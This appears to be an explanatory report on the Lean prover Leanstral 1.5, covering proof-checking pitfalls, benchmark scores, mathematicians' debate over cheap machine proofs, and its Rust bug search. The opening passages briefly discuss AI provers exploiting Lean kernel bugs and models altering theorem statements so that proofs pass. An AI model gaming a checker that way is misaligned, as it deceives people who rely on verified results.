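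Anyone who used Leanstral in July would have checked its proofs with a kernel that had these bugs. An ordinary proof would not have triggered them. The user can recheck the saved file with a newer version of Lean, though the file may need repairs first. Deliberate exploits by AI provers seem to be rare. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). For a typical user, a badly stated theorem is a much more likely problem than a kernel bug.

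### Buzzard's four questions

In November, Buzzard set out four questions to ask when someone says a proof "is checked in Lean", especially if AI wrote the code. His main example was OpenAI's release of 722 papers.

1. Does the Lean statement match the ordinary mathematical one? Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. With about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all.

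2. Does the code compile? This can take serious hardware. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 500 GB.

3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? An axiom list and a tool such as comparator can answer this.

4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Other kernels, in their current versions, offer the best protection.

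Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how the answers can differ. It applies the questions to the AI-written website's own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean, but after repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. But thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files proved, which no kernel could have detected. AI agents found these errors by reading, and they may have missed others.

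### The work that remains

People used to do most of the writing of formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 work-years. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Software can also compile a proof, list its axioms and run it through several kernels with little effort.

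Someone still has to decide what to prove and check that the Lean statement means the same thing. The safest approach is to approve the statement before the model starts work and keep it in a file the model can't change. Leaving this step to Leanstral would be risky because its statements rarely had the right meaning in the AIPROVER tests.

The reader must also check the definitions. This is quick for a lemma that uses only familiar Mathlib terms, but it can be a research project for something like the classification of finite simple groups. Even experts may miss an error. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announces a bet that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and take experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to catch.

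Cheap proofs make it easier to test a statement. A user can ask Leanstral to find an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which would show that they don't contradict each other, or try a specific case. For n = 20, 3 and 3 satisfy the false Goldbach theorem, even though they plainly don't add up to 20. But a person has to choose good tests and recognise a wrong answer.

Larger projects need agreement on which definitions to use and how they fit together. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

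Software specifications have the same problem. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in order", and Lean will accept a proof of this. The engineer has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. When Leanstral writes the specification itself, as in Mistral's search for bugs in Rust code, a wrong specification can instead cause correct code to be flagged as having a bug.

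## What mathematicians get: benchmark results, repository work and the problem of understanding

Leanstral 1.5 can prove competition problems and most graduate exercises in algebra, but it completes fewer than half of the tasks that Mistral took from a working Lean project, even with eight attempts. It is therefore most useful to people who already write Lean and want help with the tedious parts. Since OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, mathematicians have argued fiercely about whether cheap proofs are good for mathematics as a whole.

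### Competition problems and graduate algebra

MiniF2F, the easiest of Mistral's tests, is a collection of competition problems that range from elementary exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad level. It has a validation set, which developers can use while they tune a system, and a test set for the final score. Mistral reports that Leanstral 1.5 scored 100% on both.

Jiang, He and colleagues noted in *FATE* (2025) that the best provers were already approaching 100% on miniF2F by late 2025, so Leanstral's perfect score is weak evidence of how it compares with other good provers. The score also depends on generous limits, since the same model solved only about a third of the miniF2F problems under the tighter limits of SEBK4C's test.

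Jiang and colleagues designed FATE as a harder test. They argue that competitions often reward clever tricks, while modern mathematics builds on layers of abstract theory. FATE-H contains 100 algebra problems at the level of a graduate course or an honours exam, and FATE-X contains 100 at the level of a PhD qualifying exam or above. Nearly twenty postdocs and PhDs in algebra chose candidate problems from textbooks, exams and research papers. Five Mathlib contributors then wrote the Lean statements, and two reviewers each spent over 20 hours checking them.

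Thirty-eight of the FATE-X problems use concepts that Mathlib did not define at the time, such as Gorenstein rings, so the problem files have to define them. This makes the problems much harder for a prover, because it receives the definitions without the basic lemmas that a library would normally supply, and it has to prove those lemmas before it can start on the problem.

Leanstral 1.5 solved 87 problems in FATE-H and 34 in FATE-X. In 2025 the best model Jiang and colleagues tested solved three in FATE-H and none in FATE-X, even with 64 attempts at each problem. Some of this improvement comes from the fact that Leanstral gets the compiler's error messages and can correct its code. The 2025 models wrote a whole proof without feedback from Lean, and their most common mistakes were citing Mathlib results that don't exist and misusing Lean itself. Their reasoning in ordinary language was right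 much more often than their Lean code.

Mistral calls both FATE scores a new state of the art. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 at 80 on FATE-H and 33 on FATE-X. Leanstral's lead was clear on FATE-H, but on FATE-X it was only one problem in 100, which could easily be chance. AxProverBase, another prover in Mistral's comparison, was further behind, with 24 on FATE-X according to Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on FATE-X*. People could download Leanstral, but not Seed-Prover.

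Leanstral's scores are also higher than those of human specialists, but the conditions were very different. Jiang and colleagues gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra two and a half hours for five problems, and the participants solved 73% of those from FATE-H and 21% of those from FATE-X. They could write in ordinary mathematical language, which is far quicker than writing Lean, but half an hour is not long for a qualifying-exam problem. Mistral gives no limit on time, tokens or attempts for FATE in the text of its announcement.

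### Tasks from the Fermat project

FLTEval is closer to what a mathematician would use Leanstral for. Mistral built it from the public project, led by Kevin Buzzard, to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Contributors submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before adding them to the shared code. According to Mistral AI's March announcement, the model has to complete all the proofs in a pull request and correctly define any new mathematical concepts. It works with other people's files and conventions, as a new contributor would.

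The table combines Mistral's March and July results. The cost is for running the whole benchmark.

| Model | Attempts per task | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | $1,650 | 39.6 |
| Leanstral (March) | 1 | $18 | 21.9 |
| Leanstral (March) | 2 | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral (March) | 8 | $145 | 31.0 |
| Leanstral (March) | 16 | $290 | 31.9 |
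| Leanstral 1.5 | 1 | Not given | 28.9 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 8 | About $236 | 43.2 |

Mistral's two announcements give different pass@8 scores for the March model. In March, Mistral reported 31.0 for eight attempts and 31.9 for sixteen, but in July it wrote that pass@8 had risen from 31.9 to 43.2. The July announcement's single-attempt score for the old model, 21.9, matches the March figure, so Mistral probably copied the pass@8 score from the wrong row rather than testing the old model again. If so, the real gain at eight attempts is 12.2 points instead of 11.3.

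In March, Mistral emphasised the comparison with Sonnet. Two attempts with Leanstral cost $36 and scored 26.3, while Sonnet cost $549 and scored 23.7. Leanstral was about fifteen times cheaper, but with a single attempt it scored only 21.9, below Sonnet.

In July, Mistral compared Leanstral 1.5 with Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the March table. Leanstral beat Opus by 3.6 points at one-seventh of the cost when given eight attempts, but remained well behind with a single attempt. The table's figure of $236 for Leanstral assumes that Opus still cost $1,650. Each pass through the benchmark therefore cost about $29, compared with $18 in March, so the new model probably writes more per attempt.

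Giving Leanstral more attempts is fair for proofs, because Lean identifies the one that works. But Lean accepts any well-formed definition, including one that describes the wrong concept. A benchmark can compare the model's definition with the one the project adopted, but a mathematician who needs a new definition has no such reference and would have to read all eight versions.

If the scores are percentages, as the term pass@k implies, a user can expect Leanstral 1.5 to finish fewer than three in ten such tasks on the first attempt. That estimate may be slightly high, because the project's code is public and some of the answers may have been in the model's training data. The same could be true of the Claude models.

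### Which comparisons are out of date

Mistral compared Leanstral 1.5 with models that newer ones have since replaced. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, a system that connects Anthropic's Fable 5 to Lean without further training. EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper describes several established benchmarks as close to saturation, citing Mistral's 100% on miniF2F, for example.

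Open-weight models have overtaken Leanstral on PutnamBench too. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh et al., 2026) proved 670 problems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at $0.17 each, including the cost of failed attempts. That model has no special training in Lean, so the result further weakens the case for specialist provers. The PutnamBench leaderboard also has an open-weight entry, Mistral Prover, at 97.9%, though it receives a proof of each problem in ordinary language.

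Neither of these evaluations included FATE, so it is harder to tell whether newer models have overtaken Leanstral on that benchmark. In Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Lean Finder V2*, Anthropic's coding agent with Sonnet 5 solved 39.3% of FATE-H, less than half of Leanstral's score. But the agent could spend only $1 per problem, and the experiment was meant to compare search tools, so the result doesn't show that Leanstral is the better prover.

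FLTEval has become somewhat less informative since Anthropic completed its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Anthropic took a different route from Buzzard's project and used dozens of agents, so its success can't be converted into an FLTEval score. The model behind that proof would still probably score higher than Opus 4.6.

### Where Leanstral can help

Leanstral's most natural use is filling the gaps that a mathematician has marked with `sorry` in a formalisation. Mistral trained it on this kind of task. Filling one gap is often easier than completing a whole pull request, so Leanstral may succeed more often here than on FLTEval.

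Leanstral is most likely to fail on gaps that involve concepts Mathlib lacks. On 450 graduate-level statements about random processes, Eureka proved 97% of those that use existing definitions but only 72% of those that assume the properties of objects Mathlib doesn't define. Leanstral's results on FATE-X show a similar weakness. Someone working in a well-covered area such as group theory can expect much more help than someone whose subject Mathlib barely covers.

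Finding the right lemma is another common obstacle. Lu and colleagues found that people and coding agents search Mathlib with short, vague queries. In their example, the query "constant function invariant under input negation" is meant to find a theorem that constant functions are even, but leaving out the word "even" moved the theorem from first place in the results to seventh. A search tool trained on such queries raised the agent's FATE-H score to the 39.3% mentioned above, from 36.0% with the next-best tool. Better search might help Leanstral users in a similar way, without changing the model.

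Leanstral is well suited to repairing proofs after a software update, because the old proof is a guide and Lean reports where it breaks. The `def` and `abbrev` case from March is an example. Mistral has given no success rate for repairs, and some updates change a definition so much that the old argument no longer works.

The model can also test a lemma before anyone builds on it. Suppose an algebraist hopes that a finite group must be commutative if all its smaller subgroups are. The six ways to rearrange three objects form a counterexample, because this group isn't commutative but all its smaller subgroups are. Mistral trained Leanstral both to prove and to disprove statements, so it may find such an example and save the algebraist a week of wasted work. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the user learns very little about whether the lemma is true.

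Published statements can fail this kind of test. Eureka couldn't prove 96 statements about random processes, and when Ganguly and colleagues gave it an hour to refute each one, it refuted two.

Using AI to write out a proof in Lean can also help when the proof fails, because it can reveal what is missing. Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist with no experience of Lean, sent a number theory journal a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries. A reviewer doubted it and suggested formalising it with AI coding agents. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how the formalisation went smoothly until the last step, which depended on a claim left unproved in the manuscript. The work took months and didn't involve Leanstral.

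The outside tests of Leanstral discussed earlier support using it to prove statements that a person has already written. They don't show how often a mathematician would keep the proofs it produces.

### The quarrel over OpenAI's 722 papers

Leanstral 1.5 came out in a summer when AI systems were solving famous problems almost every week. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger among mathematicians after OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had solved one of the best-known open problems. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas wrote that he didn't expect anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem.

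On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of the papers, according to *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026). Buzzard's November count of 290 results with Lean code is higher, perhaps because OpenAI added more code or because a paper can contain several results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Retraction Watch report, dated two days after the release, that OpenAI was withdrawing some of the preprints.

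The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton have opposed this view of proof for almost fifty years. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing its proof. They now argue that machines have made proofs nearly free to produce, while human attention is as limited as ever. On their view, a company that publishes hundreds of unread papers makes mathematicians check its work for free.

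Checking the papers in Lean would not satisfy them. They say a machine-verified proof conveys one bit of information, whether it passed, and doesn't show why anyone would try that approach or how to use the idea elsewhere. Their example is Euler's formula, which says that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, the result is 0. Mathematicians argued over such exceptions for about a century and arrived at the modern definition of the shapes for which the formula holds. They can't have that kind of argument about a proof that nobody reads.

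Their point about attention is convincing, and the withdrawals support it. But they overstate it when they say an unreadable proof has practically no use. A mathematician who wants to rely on a lemma benefits from knowing it is true, even before understanding why. A prover that finds counterexamples could also contribute to the kind of debate that followed Euler's formula, although people would have to decide what to do about the exceptions.

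In a lecture that Panidapu quotes, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who works on formalisation, says that automatic formalisation works only because it "sits on top of" Mathlib, which people wrote over many years. Even the most impressive projects of early 2026, such as the 200,000-line formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres, relied on people to set up suitable definitions first. Leanstral's lower score on FATE-X suggests that it depends on Mathlib in the same way.

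Kontorovich also distinguishes proving a result from "canonization", which means making it general, efficient and compatible with the rest of mathematics so that others can reuse it. A proof that Lean accepts can be far from this standard, as with Anthropic's huge formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that the formalisation takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores.

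Buzzard nevertheless plans to continue the original project, whose aims include adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and writing an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. Anthropic followed a 1995 exposition, and Buzzard doubts that the company will do either. The formalisation is valuable because it shows what machines can now check, but Buzzard says it tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, which nearly everyone already believed.

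Machine-written Lean can sometimes be reused in other machine-written proofs, though. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Buzzard says that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon", because the later parts of the proof rest on the earlier ones. Such code can still be too long or too specialised for Mathlib, where people have to review and maintain every contribution.

### Replies from mathematicians

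András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks critics confuse the purpose of mathematics with the enjoyment of doing it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that research should enlarge public knowledge, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He says nobody would accept cancer researchers refusing a quick cure from AI because they valued the slow process of experiment. It is hard to justify keeping AI away from unsolved problems if they matter to the public, and unclear why the public should pay for work on them if they don't.

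Juhász's argument is a strong reply to people who want to reserve problems for humans. It is a weaker reply to DeMillo and Lipton, because it is about proofs that people can read, study and generalise, and many machine-written proofs don't yet allow that. The comparison with medicine is also limited, because a patient can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands, whereas much of the benefit of a theorem in pure mathematics comes from understanding it.

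Some people have started reading OpenAI's papers for methods that others could use. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) extracts lemmas, constructions and proof techniques from them and identifies eleven recurring patterns. One is the use of established methods in new settings, which is evidence that the release is not all noise. Another is "rediscovery without citation", which confirms that readers have to work out for themselves which ideas are new.

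In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman of Princeton (2026) accepts that proofs are becoming easy to produce and argues that mathematicians therefore have to decide openly which questions deserve attention and what counts as good research. Solving a hard problem used to settle most questions about whether the work was important, but machines can now solve hard problems too. Outsiders may accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts, but Braverman considers that part of the job. Nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold if someone discovered how to make it cheaply.

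Braverman's answer fits Leanstral better than OpenAI's release. OpenAI chose the problems, produced the papers and left other people to sort through them. A Leanstral user chooses the theorem, usually because some larger piece of work needs it, and is the first person with a reason to read the proof. The time spent on the proof is therefore mostly that of the person who wanted the result. This changes if the user posts hundreds of proofs and asks others to assess them, which a free model also makes easier.

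DeMillo and Lipton sensibly suggest that in such cases, whoever produces a result has to show why it matters. They point out that the American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks at its meetings. Someone who used Leanstral to prove something new could present it there, but would have to be able to explain it.

### What a small model adds beside the largest proofs

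The gap between Leanstral and the strongest systems became obvious on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the primes are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no paper. According to Fukui, he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document.

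Dozens of people rebuilt the proof within a day. On 21 November, Lean's development organisation and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and proof were correct and met all four of Buzzard's criteria. By 25 November there was a 112,827-line version, about 150 times shorter than the original. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Fukui says that mathematicians have not yet read and absorbed the argument, and a 265-page guide for human readers still assumes thirteen of the necessary facts.

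Fukui sees this as a partial answer to DeMillo and Lipton. They were right that accepting a proof is a social process, but much of that process now happens before the proof, when people agree on the formal statement, and after it, when they work out why the theorem is true. Lean checks the proof itself. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case for this, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts worldwide wanted to examine the result. A lemma from an unknown user's Leanstral session will not attract that attention.

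Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem used about six billion output tokens, more than 2,000 times the length of Leanstral's longest reported run. Nothing suggests that Leanstral could produce a proof on this scale. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the theorem statements and their dependencies.

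Organising the work that way could let smaller models do part of it. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and many of them are probably far easier to prove than the whole. A project could follow Tao's advice and try a cheap model on each one first. Leanstral could make that first attempt, but so could the DeepSeek model behind Eureka, which currently looks like better value.

Individuals also have other options. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. Eureka is a public service on a supercomputer in Texas for people with an approved account, and anyone can run its software elsewhere. In September, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) compared Lean with Python, saying that people no longer need to write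 either by hand because AI can generate it.

Leanstral's main advantage over a Claude subscription is the control users get by running their own copy. DeepSeek's open weights offer the same control, but V4 Flash, the version before the one Eureka uses, is much larger than Leanstral. A department with two H200 GPUs may choose Leanstral because it is smaller.

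## What software engineers get: a worked proof and a search for bugs in Rust code

Leanstral 1.5 can prove useful facts about small programs, and Mistral AI has also used it to look for bugs in unverified code. Mistral announced in July that the model had proved how fast a data structure is. It had also searched 57 Rust repositories and found 11 genuine bugs, along with 36 false alarms. The proof is the more impressive result, because ordinary tests can catch bugs like the one Mistral describes.

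### Why verified software is rare

The best-known example of how much work formal verification takes is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Brendan (2026), in *Leanstral and the Economics of Proof*, gives the usual figures of 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years to verify 8,700 lines of C code. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of code.

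At the same rate, a library of 1,000 lines would need 23,000 lines of proof and more than two years of one person's work. The proof also depends on the details of the code, so changing the program usually means changing the proof. Few companies would pay for this much work on anything less critical than a kernel, a cryptographic library or a flight controller.

If a model writes most of the proof, the main remaining work is deciding what the program should do and stating it exactly. Brendan therefore expects verification to spread to parsers, network protocols and storage engines. The argument relies partly on a price of $36 per proof attempt for the first Leanstral, but $36 covered two attempts at every FLTEval task. Those tasks are mathematical, so they show little about the cost of verifying software.

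### The AVL tree

A binary search tree stores entries so that a program can find one without looking at them all. Each entry has up to two branches, with smaller entries on the left and larger ones on the right, so every comparison rules out a whole branch. But if someone adds 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, each number goes to the right of the one before. The tree turns into a chain, and finding the last of a million entries takes a million comparisons.

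An AVL tree prevents this by keeping the heights of the two branches at every entry within one level of each other. After someone adds 1, 2 and 3, the entry 1 has two levels on its right and none on its left. The program then rotates the tree, moving 2 to the top and putting 1 and 3 on either side.

This rule limits the height of the whole tree. The AVL tree with the fewest entries for its height h has a top entry, one branch of height h − 1 and one of height h − 2. If N(h) is the number of entries in that tree, then

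N(h) = N(h − 1) + N(h − 2) + 1.

The sequence starts with N(1) = 1 and N(2) = 2, continues with 4, 7, 12, 20, and reaches 832,039 at height 28 and 1,346,268 at height 29. A tree with a million entries can therefore have at most 28 levels.

Lean treats two functions as equal if they always return the same results, even if one is much slower, so an ordinary theorem about a function can't describe its speed. To make running time provable, the code in Mistral's example uses a type called `TimeM`, which pairs each result with a count of the steps taken to compute it. When one operation follows another, `TimeM` adds their counts. Programmers call a type with this kind of chaining rule a monad.

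Leanstral proved that an insertion takes at most 48 steps per level of height, plus a constant. The argument is a structural induction, which means that it establishes the claim for an empty tree and then for larger trees built from smaller ones. To insert an entry, the program compares it with the top entry, inserts it into one of the branches and rebalances if necessary. Suppose the work at the top never exceeds 48 steps, and inserting into a branch of height h takes at most 48h + c. The total for a tree of height h + 1 is then at most

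48 + (48h + c) = 48(h + 1) + c.

Most of the effort goes into showing that the work at the top stays within its limit in every case, including each kind of rotation. The step counts are mixed in with the program's branching, so Leanstral had to unfold the `TimeM` operations layer by layer to add up the steps. It then proved that height grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, and did the same for deletion.

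For a million entries, the bound is 48 × 28 = 1,344 steps plus the constant. A billion entries can have at most 42 levels, which gives 2,016 steps plus the constant, so a thousand times as much data raises the bound by only about half. The steps are whichever operations the code is written to count, and converting them to seconds would take measurements on a real machine.

This was the run that used 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions. Its estimated cost of $2 to $13 is less than most engineers earn in 15 minutes. The mathematics has been in textbooks for decades, but Leanstral's proof covers a particular implementation rather than just the algorithm. This matters if, for example, an attacker can choose the data and look for an order of entries that makes the program slow.

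The theorem covers only speed. An insertion function that discarded the new entry would also meet the bound. To trust the tree, an engineer would need proofs of other properties, such as that insertion adds the new entry and keeps the existing ones. Mistral also reports only one success, so readers can't tell how often the model would complete a proof of this length.

### How the bug search works

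For the second case, Mistral built an automatic pipeline with four stages.

1. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. Leanstral reads the code, infers what the programmer intended and writes properties that the code should have.
3. Leanstral tries to prove each property, with up to four attempts.
4. If all four attempts fail, it tries to prove the opposite, again with up to four attempts.

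According to Lean's page on the tool, Son Ho, Jonathan Protzenko and Aymeric Fromherz developed Aeneas and first presented it in 2022. The main difficulty in translating Rust to Lean is that Rust programs change values in memory, while Lean functions only compute outputs from inputs. Aeneas handles this by relying on Rust's compiler, which enforces strict rules about which part of a program may change a value at any moment. It can therefore turn a Rust function that adds 1 to a number in place into a Lean function that takes the old number and returns the new one.

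*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) explains that every translated function has three possible outcomes: `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust program would crash, and `div` if it would run forever. An addition gives `fail` if its result is too large for its type, so "this function never crashes" becomes an exact statement that Leanstral can try to prove.

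The fourth stage makes the results much more useful because a failed proof alone doesn't show whether a property is false or just too hard for the model to prove. A proof of the opposite shows that the property is false, often by supplying an input for which it fails. Some properties will remain undecided after all eight attempts. Mistral doesn't report how many, or how many properties it proved, so readers can't estimate how many bugs the search missed.

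Across the 57 repositories, the pipeline flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to genuine bugs, and five of those had not been reported on GitHub, which is about one new bug for every eleven repositories. An engineer who wants to repeat the search can get Aeneas and the Leanstral weights, but would have to write the software that connects them, because the July announcement doesn't offer the pipeline.

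### The 36 false alarms

Lean had checked a disproof of every flagged property, so the other 36 were false of the translated code. The most likely explanation is that Leanstral misidentified what the programmer intended.

Such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose a function averages two numbers by adding them and halving the sum. Leanstral might require it to work for all pairs of numbers, then disprove this with two whose sum is too large for the type. If the program only averages percentages, its author would not call that a bug. The function doesn't state this restriction, which may be in another file or only in the author's head.

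Some code overflows on purpose. The security company Trail of Bits built a tool that makes programs written in Go, another language, crash when an integer overflows. Trail of Bits explains in *Detect Go’s silent arithmetic bugs with go-panikint* (2025) that it had to let programmers mark an operation as harmless with a comment. Leanstral had no such comments to go by. Mistral hasn't broken down the 36 cases, so some could also come from differences between the Rust code and its translation.

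Leanstral can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real bug, because the search takes its specification from the code. If a billing function rounds every price down when it should round to the nearest cent, the model may infer that rounding down was intended and prove that the function does so correctly.

The false alarms are tolerable. If it takes 15 minutes to assess a flag, 47 flags take just under 12 hours, or a little over an hour per genuine bug. The programmers who wrote the code could assess the flags faster because they know what they meant it to do. They could also read the list of properties before the model starts proving anything and delete the wrong ones.

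### The varinteger bug

The only bug Mistral describes is in varinteger, a Rust library that stores whole numbers in as few bytes as possible. Small numbers take fewer bytes than large ones, but computers normally store a negative number such as −1 with the same bits as a huge positive number. Zigzag encoding solves this by assigning codes alternately to positive and negative numbers, so numbers close to zero get small codes.

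| Original number | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2⁶³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2⁶⁴ − 1 |

A program decodes an even number by halving it. It can decode an odd number by adding 1, halving the result and making it negative, so 3 becomes 4, then 2, then −2. The largest number that fits in 64 bits, 2⁶⁴ − 1, is odd, so the decoder adds 1 and the result no longer fits.

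In debug mode, which programmers use during development, Rust detects the overflow and the program crashes. In release mode, the usual setting for finished software, the sum wraps around to 0 and the program continues. A decoder that follows the steps above would then return 0 instead of the correct −9,223,372,036,854,775,808.

In simplified notation, a property that exposes the bug could look like this, where `sign` is the decoding function:

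```lean
theorem sign_never_fails (n : U64) : ∃ r, sign n = ok r
```

The claim is that for every 64-bit number n, decoding succeeds and returns some result r. The largest 64-bit number is a counterexample, which is enough to disprove the claim. The disproof is much shorter than the AVL proof.

Other libraries avoid the addition. The decoder in Materialize's published Rust code shifts the bits one place to the right and flips them all if the stored number was odd. No step can overflow, and 2⁶⁴ − 1 correctly decodes to −2⁶³.

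Varinteger has 94 lines of code, and 13 other packages use it, three of them directly, according to lib.rs' *varinteger*. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software packages, recorded 330,680 downloads by April 2026 and a last release in July 2018. No fix had been released by 26 July 2026, more than three weeks after Mistral's announcement, when docs.rs' *varinteger 1.0.6* still showed the 2018 version. The maintainers may have fixed the code without releasing a new version, but most users would not have received the fix.

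A commenter on Hacker News noticed that someone had filed an issue about the same bug on the library's GitHub page a week before the announcement. The commenter wondered whether that person worked on Leanstral or whether Leanstral had picked up the issue. Mistral may well have reported the bug itself before the announcement, which would fit the timing, but this is unconfirmed.

### Would fuzzing have missed it?

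Mistral calls the bug "an edge case that testing and fuzzing would typically miss". Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. But several people on Hacker News pointed out that fuzzers deliberately try extreme values. Mistral would be right if the inputs were purely random 64-bit numbers, since each would have a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of being the largest one.

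One of them wrote a round-trip test for varinteger that encodes a number, decodes it and checks that it comes back unchanged. Proptest, a library that generates inputs for such tests, found failures in less than a second. However, the failure it displayed was a crash during a multiplication, while Mistral's bug is in an addition. The smallest failing input was 2⁶². Zigzag encoding doubles positive numbers, which gives 2⁶³, one more than the largest signed 64-bit number.

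The experiment therefore shows only that varinteger had another overflow that was very easy to find. After a fix to the encoder, the same test would probably have found Mistral's bug too, because −2⁶³ is an obvious number to try and is encoded as the value that breaks the decoder. Another Rust library on docs.rs includes −2⁶³ in a handwritten round-trip test of just nine numbers.

Fuzzing can still miss overflows because, as Klaus and colleagues point out, it detects only visible failures such as crashes and hangs. In release mode, varinteger just returns a wrong number. The remedy is to make overflows crash the program, as Rust's debug mode already does and as Trail of Bits did for Go. When the company fuzzed the Cosmos SDK this way, it found that certain large values in a query made the software return an empty list of validators.

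Engineers can also check all inputs without Lean. Kani, for example, checks Rust code exhaustively within set limits, such as a maximum number of passes through a loop. Amazon's *s2n-quic-core 0.81.0*, which has its own variable-length integers, includes a single round-trip test that can run either on generated values or as a Kani proof. *Kani*, a paper about the tool, reports six previously unknown bugs in industrial Rust projects. It also describes a campaign to verify Rust's standard library by running more than 16,000 Kani checks on every code change.

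Another Hacker News user asked an AI system to find bugs in the varinteger library from its source code alone, and it found the same bug. The user concluded that the bug wasn't especially tricky and that too few people had looked at the code.

Mistral's claim about fuzzing is therefore wrong for this kind of library, and the example is a weak argument for formal verification. The advantage of a proof is clearer when there is no bug, because a proof that the corrected decoder works would cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs, not just the ones tested.

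### Independent results

In a project for the Ethereum Foundation, Klaus and colleagues at Runtime Verification also translated cryptographic code from Rust to Lean, using Aeneas or a similar tool called Hax. But people wrote the specifications, and AI provers then helped with the proofs.

One target was a function that decides how far to shrink data in each round of a calculation, within certain limits. The team stated six theorems about it, including that the result never exceeds the allowed maximum. Aleph proved two in February 2026, and the other four were still unproved when the paper came out in May.

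In the team's experience, AI provers handled routine logic and simple arithmetic well but did not find loop invariants, which are statements that remain true on every pass through a loop. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant could be that the running total equals the sum of the items so far. The right invariant is often the main idea of a proof about a program, and people still had to find it. The team had only a few examples, though, and AI provers have improved quickly since then.

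VeriSoftBench is a collection of 500 proof tasks from real Lean projects about software, including compilers and type systems. Lwin's October results cover several general-purpose models tested on 100 of these tasks. The table shows some of those results. Rows marked "with framework" used Lwin's own framework, and the last two rows are earlier published scores.

| System | Solved (of 100) | Solved using only Lean's standard axioms | Total cost |
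|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5, with framework | 100 | 96 | $111 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, with framework | 100 | 88 | $62 |
| Aleph Prover | 94 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Aristotle | 69 | Not reported | Not reported |

The stricter count is lower mainly because some of the projects contain unfinished proofs or rely on compiled code that the kernel doesn't check. A new proof that uses a lemma that depends on either isn't fully checked, even if everything the model added is sound. An engineer working in an existing project has the same problem.

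The cost was $62 for 100 tasks, or 62 cents per proof. With GPT-6 Astra and some guidance from a person, Lwin's framework also produced a much larger, 28,600-line proof that every program in a certain small formal language eventually stops.

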